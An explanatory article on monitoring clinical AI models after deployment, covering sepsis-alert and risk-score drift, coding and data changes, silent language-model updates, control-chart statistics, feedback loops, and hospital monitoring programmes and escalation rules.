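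CHAI's planned network of laboratories never opened. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, promised two laboratories by the end of 2024 while members were still asking who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Republican lawmakers and a venture capital firm objected to the influence of large technology companies. The plan collapsed in early 2025, and that October two senior federal health officials wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund such laboratories.

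Anderson now considers the idea a misstep. He says health systems turned out to care more about monitoring models after deployment than about testing them before purchase. A conversation with a hospital he described as among the best resourced in the country helped change his mind. A hospital like that can test models itself, so its lack of interest is weak evidence of what a small-town hospital needs.

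Some smaller projects are continuing. BeeKeeper AI, a company working with CHAI, tests heart-failure models on patient data from two medical schools, and the American Heart Association is building a laboratory for models that predict cardiovascular disease. Neither project covers sepsis alerts. Other organisations offer accreditation or standards, but these don't measure whether a particular model works. Fierce Healthcare reports that URAC, an accreditor, reviews an organisation's AI programme and "not the commas or the coding in the tool", while companies themselves declare that they meet the Consumer Technology Association's standard for predictive health AI.

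In the newest effort, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Marcus Schabacker, who described the project, advised hospitals buying such devices to decide how they would notice a failure and who would have the authority to switch the device off.

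## What changes after a model goes live

Local validation tests a model on the patients, records and software version a hospital has at the time, all of which can change later. Performance drift, a change in a live model's accuracy over time, can start when patients, their care or the data reaching the model change, or when the developer changes the model. The first person to notice drift often has little power to correct it.

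### When patients and practice change

Within a few weeks, the Covid-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in four health systems before and after the first Covid-19 case. The study used an alert threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

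| | Third week before first case | Third week after | Fifth week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer on the wards. Their absence would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. That number rose by 43% in the six weeks between the first two columns, so the remaining patients were evidently sicker. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and severe Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could be a nuisance, because hospitals had mostly planned their response around bacterial sepsis.

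Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts, and the health system paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient was hospitalized. This is roughly what one would want to happen, since the staff who received the alerts noticed the problem and their employer could stop it. But the pause also stopped alerts about patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis. The health system could have raised the alert threshold instead, but it couldn't retrain version 1 of the model to distinguish these patients from those with Covid-19.

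A cancer model drifted in the opposite direction. It estimates which patients are likely to die soon so that doctors can talk to them about the care they would want. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) reports that the model identified far fewer high-risk patients during the pandemic, and that the decline lasted. Patients were having fewer laboratory tests, which may have contributed, because the model can't respond to abnormal results that were never recorded. The model's calibration and overall ability to rank patients didn't decline markedly. Nurses at Michigan couldn't ignore the number of alerts they were getting, but an oncologist who gets fewer prompts has little reason to complain. An analyst who counted the prompts each month would probably have noticed the decline first.

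A much larger study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a risk score used by the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to US veterans. The score estimates a veteran's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The researchers compared its results for 2016 and 2020, with more than five million veterans in each year. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers reported an increase of 18,288 false positives.

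Most of that fall happened because fewer veterans went into hospital or died. The VA ranks veterans against each other, so the top tenth is the same size however many people are about to fall ill. In 2016, about 38 of every 1,000 veterans went into hospital or died within the 90 days, and 18 of them were in the top tenth. By 2020, 30 did, and 14 of them were in the top tenth. The top tenth included just under half of these veterans in both years, so the score had hardly become worse at ranking them. But a nurse who phoned everyone in the top tenth in 2020 would have reached fewer people who were about to need help.

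The drift also distorted one of the VA's quality measures, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. The measure barely changed, from about 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the share whom the score had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%. A manager who looked only at this measure would have thought the programme was reaching the same kind of patient as before. The VA had the outcome data to discover this and the authority to change the score, but no single clinic could have seen the pattern.

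### How calibration fails while AUROC holds

The VA score's AUROC stayed stable even though its highest predicted risks no longer matched what happened to patients. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, had already found the same pattern in a different set of VA models. They trained seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using hospital admissions from 2003, and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well but increasingly overestimated their risk.

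A model can rank patients by risk almost as well as before while overestimating the risks themselves. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of kidney injury and another 1,000 a 5% risk. At first the predictions are accurate, and 200 patients in the first group and 50 in the second develop kidney injury. Hospitals then become better at preventing the condition, and the numbers halve to 100 and 25. Patients in the first group are still four times as likely to be injured as those in the second, so the AUROC barely changes, falling from 0.67 to 0.66. But the model still predicts 250 injuries when only 125 occur. If the hospital gives extra blood tests to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%, it now gives them to 1,000 people whose real risk is 10%.

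Davis and colleagues found that changes in the rate of kidney injury were strongly linked to the growing overestimates. The error kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine-learning models, including a neural network. The researchers recommended updating models when accuracy is changing quickly instead of relying only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule.

The repair can be fairly simple. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients. In the invented example, it would halve each patient's predicted risk. A hospital with an analyst and enough recorded outcomes could do this without understanding the developer's formula. Recalibration would do little to improve the VA's high-risk list, because lowering everyone's predicted risk leaves the same people in the top tenth.

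### Models that didn't drift

Some models stay accurate for long periods. Dutta and colleagues measured version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham every week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a year of monitoring, starting in October 2021, of a model meant to reduce unnecessary blood cultures. The model's AUROC averaged 0.78, about the same as in its original tests, and its calibration was good. The patients included 328 with Covid-19, although the training data had included none.

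These results are reassuring, but neither study lasted more than a year. The VA score also showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but it drifted in 2020, so the earlier stability would have been a poor reason to check it less often.

### When the data change

A model can also lose accuracy because staff record the same patients differently. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, which nobody retrained or adjusted during the study. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. Four anonymous systems in one organisation can't show how common this is, and the association doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. Still, missing results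 are a plausible cause, and the hospital's IT staff can check for them.

American hospitals changed how they recorded diagnoses in 2015, when they switched from ICD-9 codes to ICD-10. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. A model that looks for a history of kidney disease under the old codes will miss a patient whose doctor recorded it under a new one, unless somebody has translated between the two sets.

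*AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to a STAT investigation, tested imitations of commercial sepsis models built from hospital records. Over a decade, the AUROC of the one that used the same inputs as Epic's model fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to guessing. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) attributes the decline to the new codes and to the hospital acquiring several others. But this was the steepest fall among the models tested. The imitation was also a neural network, whereas version 1 of Epic's model was a logistic regression, so the live alert's performance may have changed quite differently.

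A later study of the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, gives a better idea of how the coding change affected models. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital. They trained a separate model on each year and tested it on all twelve years. The models generally did best when the training year and the test year fell on the same side of the coding change. The death rate was steady, so it can't explain the pattern, which appeared even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad categories to soften the change. Admission dates in the database are approximate, which may have made the break look sharper than it was, but the main result held when the researchers used three-year periods.

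The practical effect of ageing may be smaller than one would expect from a fall to 0.525. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with the earlier patients. Most intensive care units could cope with that, although a missed case could still harm the patient.

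Hospitals knew the date of the coding change in advance, but laboratory changes are local, and it is hard to guess which ones will matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the use of a model that predicts death in hospital, with records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected no shift in the data when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. When the number of BNP and D-dimer tests changed at another hospital (doctors use the first to look for heart failure and the second for blood clots), the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A laboratory manager told to report only important changes would probably have reported the new troponin test and left out the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing.

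Ordering policies can have the same effect. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that associates a lactate order with a high chance of sepsis, because doctors used to order the test when they were worried. If a new policy requires the test more often, an order becomes weaker evidence of sepsis. The Arkansas health system whose sepsis alert comes with a preselected lactate order could weaken its model in this way, if the model uses those orders.

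Changes to record templates can cause less noticeable problems. Suppose nurses used to tick a box if a patient was confused, and a redesigned admission form now fills in "not confused" unless they change it. A model that uses this field then receives thousands of "not confused" entries that no nurse consciously made. The informatics team that redesigned the form may not know that a model depends on the old one.

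*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 experts. Nearly all the model failures they described were discovered by chance or through improvised checks. One of the experts, a computer scientist, recalled a laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense.

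As with the change of lactate units, the people who make this kind of change know about it first, and only their employer can require them to tell the model's operational owner.

### When the developer changes the model

Developers also update their models. Each customer decided when to move to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. This protected hospitals from a sudden change in their alerts but let many of them keep using a poor model.

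Language models are different because the customer often doesn't control the version. Hospitals use them to draft notes from recorded visits, summarise records and answer clinicians' questions. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026). If a vendor uses another company's language model, an update to that model can alter the notes without any visible change to the product's own code (*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026).

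Chatbots' medical advice can change noticeably within a year. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on the same 12 cases in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and others were further away. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so model updates may not explain every change. *AI in respiratory care* tested six language models on questions about lung disease for seven days in a row and found no trend in their accuracy. A week is too short to rule out longer-term drift, but the result suggests that the models' accuracy doesn't drift from day to day.

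A hospital often can't tell from a product's name which version it has. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that medical scores varied between releases with the same name, such as the July and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, makes a similar complaint about research on "GPT-4", a name that covered several versions. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and its results on medical licensing questions also changed. A hospital that buys a tool because of a favourable study may therefore get a version that the study didn't test.

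An update can also change how strict a model is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of language models that mark essays. All five updates changed how severely the models marked, some making them harsher and others more lenient, even among models from the same company. If a hospital used a language model to rate the urgency of patients' messages, a similar change could double or halve the number rated urgent.

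The vendor can substantially change how the system behaves without changing the underlying model, by rewriting the instructions it sends with each request. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as scored by another AI model, but also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. A vendor could truthfully announce this as a safety improvement, and a hospital would have no reason to object unless it had measured correct diagnoses before and after the change.

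### Whether a hospital can keep the old version

Companies that supply language models often offer dated versions, which customers can request by full name to avoid being moved to a newer one. This helps, but it may not guarantee identical behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run on the same dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. A strong effect in May had disappeared by June. The researchers concluded that the company had updated the model without announcing it. However, they couldn't inspect the model, and a change in the software that runs it might also explain the result, which comes from a single non-medical case.

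*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a smaller example from programming. One version of Claude wrote code that passed every test, but code it wrote the next day failed a security test. Changing versions caused other problems, such as output in a different format from the one requested. The tests were few and manual, and ordinary randomness could explain the security failure. In a hospital, a format change that stopped a note from filing would be easy to spot, but one that only dropped a medicine from a list would be much harder to notice.

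A hospital has the most control if it runs an openly available model on its own computers, an option that *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests. The hospital then decides when to change the model and its instructions, and can keep an old version for as long as it likes. However, keeping an old version also means keeping its mistakes, and the hospital needs staff to maintain the system. A small hospital is more likely to rent a finished product and use whatever version the supplier provides.

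The federal disclosure rule is about to end, so what a hospital learns about updates depends largely on its contract. A general promise to "improve the service" gives the hospital very little information. A more useful contract would require the vendor to announce changes to the model or its instructions in advance and give the hospital time to run both versions on the same visits. It would also specify how long the hospital can stay on the old version if the new one does worse.

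The company that updates the model knows about the change first, and a vendor that rents the model may not find out much sooner than the hospital. Clinicians may notice that their notes have become longer or that a warning has disappeared. The experts Owens and colleagues interviewed described clinical staff reporting such oddities to developers. A hospital can switch the tool off but can't restore a version the company has withdrawn.

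### Who should investigate first

These differences help explain why people disagree about responsibility. People tend to blame the developer if they are thinking of a silent update, which the developer knew about and could have tested, and the hospital if they are thinking of a redesigned admission form. When the patient population changes, as in 2020, nobody has made a mistake, and the argument is about who should have noticed and how quickly.

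Different causes can produce the same change in a model's output. If a sepsis model sends a third fewer alerts this week than last, the patients may be healthier, a blood test may have stopped reaching the model, or somebody may have installed a new version. An agreement that assigns each cause to a different party doesn't help until somebody has identified the cause. The health system is best placed to do this because it can examine the patients and the data feed and ask the developer what has changed, so it should investigate first, even if the repair turns out to be the developer's job. The developer should have to answer quickly, since a hospital could otherwise spend a week searching its laboratory records for a fault introduced by an update.

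## How hospitals monitor live models, and why the figures can mislead

A hospital can investigate a change in a live model only after somebody notices it. A chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", so checking a model once a year had seemed like a start. But a hospital that checks once a year will find a fault, on average, six months after it began.

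### What a hospital can track

A hospital can monitor a sepsis model at several points between the data feed and the patient. The earliest signals are generally the weakest evidence of its accuracy.

| What the hospital tracks | When it can know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of patients with a lactate result | Within hours | A change in what the inputs mean for a patient's risk |
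| Scores | Within a day | Errors that raise some scores and lower others |
| Number of alerts | Within a day | False alerts replacing correct ones |
| Clinicians' responses | Within days | Septic patients who got no alert |
| Sensitivity, PPV and calibration | Weeks or months | The effect of treatment on the outcome |
| Accuracy for each group of patients | Months or years | Problems in small groups |
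| Deaths and complications | Months or years | Whether the model caused the change |

Mayo Clinic mostly uses the faster signals to monitor Control Tower, a model that predicts which patients in two of its hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard that compares the past two weeks of inputs and scores with the training data. It also charts missing values and the number of predictions, which averages 80,000 a day. Four team members take monthly turns checking the dashboard every Monday and Thursday, and each check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong.

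Most of the faults in the team's log were routine IT problems, such as an expired certificate or a late database update, and the team usually fixed them the same day. A few would have lasted if left alone. The team noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests and traced it to a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise. They then linked that code to the old input. In November 2022, a change to a database of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries. Monitoring the inputs could have caught the similar fault at the hypothetical small-town hospital.

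Input checks also produce false alarms. Control Tower has 126 inputs, and the dashboard turns an input red if a statistical test finds a shift at the 5% level, so about six could turn red by chance. The dashboard therefore ranks inputs by their importance to the model, so that the person on duty knows which to check first.

Clinicians' feedback also arrives quickly, but it is hard to interpret. At the Montreal Heart Institute, Kadoury and colleagues collected 638 ratings of AI reports on heart scans over 13 weeks, and 78% were positive. The ratings covered only 15% of the reports, and clinicians were more likely to review cases that the software had flagged or that they disagreed with. The 78% is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy, although the 41 ratings that cited a missed finding are worth following up. Rising agreement between clinicians and software can also be a bad sign, because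 clinicians may be deferring to the software too readily. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulated test at two National Health Service sites, tracked agreement between clinicians and radiology software partly to look for this automation bias.

To measure a model's accuracy properly, a hospital has to know what happened to the patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that this information often comes late or can't be obtained. An analyst can label sepsis cases soon after discharge, but checking the VA's risk score means waiting 90 days, and checking the care-management score meant waiting a year. A single measure can also mislead. IHI, a nonprofit that works on health care quality, describes a readmission model that ranked patients reasonably well but was wrong about most of those it flagged. AUROC measures only the ranking, so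 it would not have revealed those errors.

### How large a fall has to be before anyone can see it

Accuracy varies from month to month by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a bad month reflects a real decline. A control chart provides one by plotting a measure over time and marking a limit that chance alone would rarely cross.

Suppose a sepsis alert's PPV is normally 25%, and the hospital sets the limit three standard errors below that. The standard error, which measures how much the monthly figure varies by chance, is

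√[PPV × (1 − PPV) ÷ number of alerts]

Now suppose the PPV falls to 15%.

| | 400 alerts a month | 40 alerts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.2 points | 6.8 points |
| Alarm limit | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| True alerts expected at a PPV of 25% | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts expected at a PPV of 15% | 60 | 6 |
| Chance of an alarm in the first month | 98% | 1% |

The larger hospital will almost certainly detect the fall at once. At the smaller one, the alarm will sound only in a month with no more than one true alert, and the average wait for such a month is about seven years. Until then, its analyst could follow the rule perfectly and report every month that the model was within limits.

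The small hospital could instead set its limit at two standard errors, or about 11%. It would then notice the fall in about four months on average, and a model whose performance had not fallen would set off a false alarm about once every five years. That is a good trade-off for one model, but a hospital with 50 models of this size would have nearly one false alarm a month, and staff would have to investigate each one.

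The hospital could also add up the evidence over time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest for a related purpose, keeps a running total of how far results fall short of what the hospital expects. At 40 alerts a month, the hospital expects 50 true alerts in five months. If it gets only 30, the shortfall is larger than chance would plausibly produce, even though no single month looked unusual. Five months is still a long time for nurses to chase false alarms, but it's much shorter than seven years.

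Ten small hospitals that pooled their results would have 400 alerts a month between them. They would probably notice within a month if a software update had lowered the PPV at all ten. A fall at only one would still go unnoticed in the pooled figure, so each hospital would have to watch its own inputs. The approach tested in *FAMOS* processes data at each site and shares only the monitoring results, which avoids moving patients' records.

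The same arithmetic limits checks on groups of patients, even at large hospitals. With the three-standard-error rule, a group that gets fewer than 27 alerts a month can never set off an alarm, because the lower limit is below zero. At a hospital with 400 alerts a month, a model could fail completely for patients under 35 without ever setting off an alarm on that group's control chart. To detect the failure, the hospital would have to combine many months of results or have a clinician read the medical records of the few patients involved.

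An alarm can sound even when the model is working as well as before, because the PPV also falls when sepsis becomes less common. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for declining performance. It also calls for methods that need few confirmed outcomes, which would help small hospitals most.

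### How a useful model spoils its own measurements

A sepsis alert is supposed to change what happens to patients, which makes its accuracy hard to measure. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without early treatment, the model flags 60, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those. The hospital's records then show 70 septic patients, of whom the model flagged 30. Its measured sensitivity is 43%, even though it flagged 60% of the patients who needed early treatment.

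In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity and *e* is the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents, then

measured sensitivity = *s* × (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *e*)

When a sepsis alert prompts treatment, the model's measured performance falls as the treatment becomes more effective. Each flagged patient whose sepsis is prevented counts as a false alarm, which lowers the positive predictive value (PPV). Measured sensitivity falls too, and would be zero if treatment prevented sepsis in every flagged patient. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off an alert that was helping to prevent sepsis.

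The number of missed patients can help to separate a useful alert from a failing one.

| | Alert with no effect | Alert prevents half of flagged cases | Model gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Flagged | 60 | 30 | 43 |
| Missed | 40 | 40 | 57 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 43% |

Sensitivity is the same in the last two columns, but missed cases rise only in the one where the model gets worse. This comparison works only if about the same number of patients are heading for sepsis in each period. In a bad winter, when more patients are heading for sepsis, missed cases would rise even if the model hadn't changed, so an analyst should treat a rise as a clue that the model may have got worse.

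*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) argues that the more effective a model and the treatment it triggers are, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate, and that refitting it to new data may not be the best response. A refitted model learns from records in which patients looked dangerously ill, were treated promptly and recovered. It may then rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

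Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death using records from one period. In the next period's records, they changed the outcomes of some patients the model had correctly flagged, as if treatment had saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process, each time resetting the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

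Even when treatment saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 44% to 27%. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The size of the effect varied with the data and assumptions. I.M. Matters (2023), which summarised the published version of the study, reports that one retraining cut specificity by 9% to 39% of its starting value.

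The largest losses may come partly from neglect as well as from successful treatment. The main simulations assumed that staff would neglect some patients with low scores, so that 1% of those the model had correctly rated as safe died. If the model has to catch 90% of deaths, a few deaths among low-scoring patients can require a much lower threshold. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining did harm even with little or no neglect. A hospital that retrains a model on records its own alerts have changed could therefore make the model worse, though not necessarily by 17 points of specificity.

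One model can also distort the data that another relies on. In a second simulation, alerts about acute kidney injury prevented some deaths. When the alerts prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, a new model for predicting death had a specificity of 54% instead of 63%. The new model's developers might not know about the kidney alert, which is another reason for the stewardship committee to keep an inventory.

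### What it costs to measure the model properly

All the remedies in *Real-world usage diminishes validity* start with recording which alerts staff acted on. Many hospitals' software doesn't do this, and Vaid and colleagues say that hospitals would have to stop using models until it does. That seems excessive for an alert that finds septic patients every day, but a hospital could reasonably refuse to retrain a model until it had such a record.

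Using the record, an analyst could leave out patients whose treatment an alert had changed, but this would remove many of the sickest patients, whom the model most needs to learn from. She could instead add an input showing which patients had an earlier alert that staff acted on. In the simulations, models relied too heavily on this input and did worse on later patients. Neither method fully restored performance. Lenert and colleagues proposed building treatment into the model itself, so that it estimates a patient's risk with and without the treatment. This addresses the problem more directly, but it requires good treatment records and assumes the analyst can account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

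The least biased way to measure the model's sensitivity is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital withholds one in ten, six of the 60 patients the model correctly flags get no alert. If all six develop sepsis, the analyst can estimate that all 60 would have developed it without an alert, and recover the true sensitivity of 60%. But alerts would have prevented sepsis in about three of those six patients. Six patients are also far too few for a reliable estimate, so the hospital would have to keep withholding alerts for months, leaving more patients without a warning.

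An ethics board might accept withholding alerts for some patients when the alert is new and its benefit is unproven, as in any trial. This would be much harder to justify once the hospital had good evidence that the alert saved lives, which is also when the ordinary figures are most misleading. A compromise is to withhold alerts only for patients just above the alert threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but this reveals little about the highest-risk patients.

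Some models have the opposite problem, because acting on a prediction makes it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. The death counts as a correct prediction, and retraining the model on such deaths lowers the predicted survival of the next similar patient. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would think the model was steadily improving. It would have to check separately how often a low score led it to withhold treatment.

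### Programmes that monitor many models

Mayo's dashboard was built for one model, but a health system with 50 needs a way to monitor them together. The best-known attempt is at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Peter Embi, who now works there, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2020 for monitoring medical algorithms, much as drugs are monitored for side effects. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, Vanderbilt's platform, VAMOS, displays accuracy, drift, fairness and responses to alerts, with limits for each measure. When a measure crosses a limit, staff can investigate, notify the teams that use the model, or update or pause it.

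*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt designed its monitoring platform through nine sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, followed by eight interviews. The researchers found it hard to support teams spread across a health system as they track a problem together. VUMC News reports that Vanderbilt researchers had earlier built a detector that continuously compares predictions with outcomes and selects data for updating the model.

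The Healthcare Innovation article gives no example of a failing model that VAMOS has exposed, and Embi called the system "a 1.0 version". He explained that in a network of hospitals using it, another hospital with more Hispanic patients might find that a shared model works badly for them. Vanderbilt could then learn of the problem before its own numbers were large enough to show it. The collaborative includes UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham, which are all large academic health systems. The small hospitals that would gain most from pooled figures may be the last to join.

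Stanford Health Care divides its monitoring into three parts, which *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) calls system integrity (whether the software is running and its data arriving), performance (whether its output is accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits patients and clinicians). Impact is easy to neglect, but even an accurate alert can be useless if the ward already treats everyone it flags.

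Even specialists can be slow to start monitoring. A radiology team described in *State of the AI* was set up in 2019 to put algorithms into clinical use, but it didn't begin monitoring them in earnest until spring 2024, when it wrote a plan for each one. So far, Mayo's log of broken queries and changed codes is better evidence for monitoring than anything published about the more ambitious platforms, though it mostly supports watching the data feed, which is the cheapest part of monitoring.

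### Checking what language models write

A sepsis prediction can be checked against whether the patient developed sepsis, but there are many acceptable ways to summarise a patient's record. Monitoring a language model therefore takes different methods, and Stanford uses several for ChatEHR, a tool that lets staff ask a model questions about a patient's record.

For fixed tasks, such as checking whether a patient is eligible for a transfer, clinicians label a set of test cases with the right answers. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team reruns these tests whenever a company updates or withdraws the underlying model. The team also periodically extracts some of the same patients' records again and compares them with the stored copies, which can reveal changes in the hospital's data that a test on stored cases alone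 would miss.

Nobody can write test cases for every question a doctor might type, so Stanford checks summaries from a 10% sample of sessions, comparing individual claims with the patient's record. Shah and colleagues estimate that the average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). These rates don't show how many of the errors mattered. A wrong date for an old operation and a wrong drug dose would each count as one error, so clinicians still need to read a sample and judge the harm.

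Reading notes is slow, so developers increasingly use a second language model to grade the first one's output against written criteria. These judges can cover thousands of notes a day, but they have a serious weakness in detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs, which were good at spotting facts that had been added or altered but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. For example, a judge could easily pass a note that leaves out a doctor's instruction to go to hospital if chest pain returns.

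In an evaluation of advice about children's care, judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. A vendor that reports a low error rate should therefore also have to disclose the judge's instructions.

The judge can also drift. An update may make it stricter or more lenient, as happened with the models that mark essays, so a fall in its scores doesn't prove that the notes have got worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having it re-score a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded. Any change in those scores shows that the judge has changed. If they stay the same while scores for current notes fall, the notes or the patients have probably changed. The fixed set can't show whether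 the judge grades notes about new kinds of patient accurately, so clinicians should also grade a random sample of recent notes without seeing the judge's scores.

The sample clinicians read has to include notes the judge passed, since those contain the errors it misses. It also has to be fairly large. If one passed note in 100 leaves out a safety instruction, clinicians would have to read about 300 passed notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

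UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how a panel chose measures for UCSF's own note-writing software. The panel rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9 and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This is a practical way to start, but it would exclude a measure that is hard to collect even if everyone considered it vital. The number of facts missing from notes could well be such a measure.

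*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written by a team mostly from Google, proposes that developers track drift and system stability while hospitals check whether the system is safe in their clinical work. It adds that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. This division of work is sensible, provided hospitals can see the developer's results. For example, a doctor who finds three bad AI-written notes in a week needs to know whether the developer changed the model that week.

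### Who acts on an alarm, and who can switch the model off

A monitoring alarm can go unanswered as easily as a clinical one. *AI in Long-Term Care* warns that a valid alert gives little protection if nobody is responsible for responding. Keyes and colleagues write plans that state who must act on each measure and what they should do. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends setting the alarm limits, the escalation route and the criteria for withdrawing the model before deployment. This is good advice because staff who like a model can explain away almost any month of poor results.

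Hospitals have no standard plan to follow. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which examined 25 reviews of the field, found that neither the thresholds for action nor the responses were well standardised.

Mayo's team uses a color code to tell clinicians about problems with Control Tower, so they can understand the warnings without knowing what calibration is. Blue means normal operation, and green means a minor change to the display. Yellow means that the model may be less reliable, for instance because its scores are a day old, and that staff should use their discretion. Red means that staff should stop using the model until the team has fixed it, for instance because an input is missing.

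A hospital could combine such a code with rules about authority. For a sepsis alert, they might look like this:

| What the hospital finds | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| An important input is missing or has the wrong unit | Warn clinicians at once, start manual screening and repair the feed | Operational owner or on-call deputy |
| PPV crosses its limit and nobody knows why | Investigate within days and warn clinicians if the cause looks serious | Operational owner |
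| Predicted risks are too high but the ranking is sound | Recalibrate and test in silent mode | Operational owner, with the committee's approval |
| The model fails on one ward or for one group | Restrict its use and give those patients another form of screening | Operational owner, with prompt committee review |
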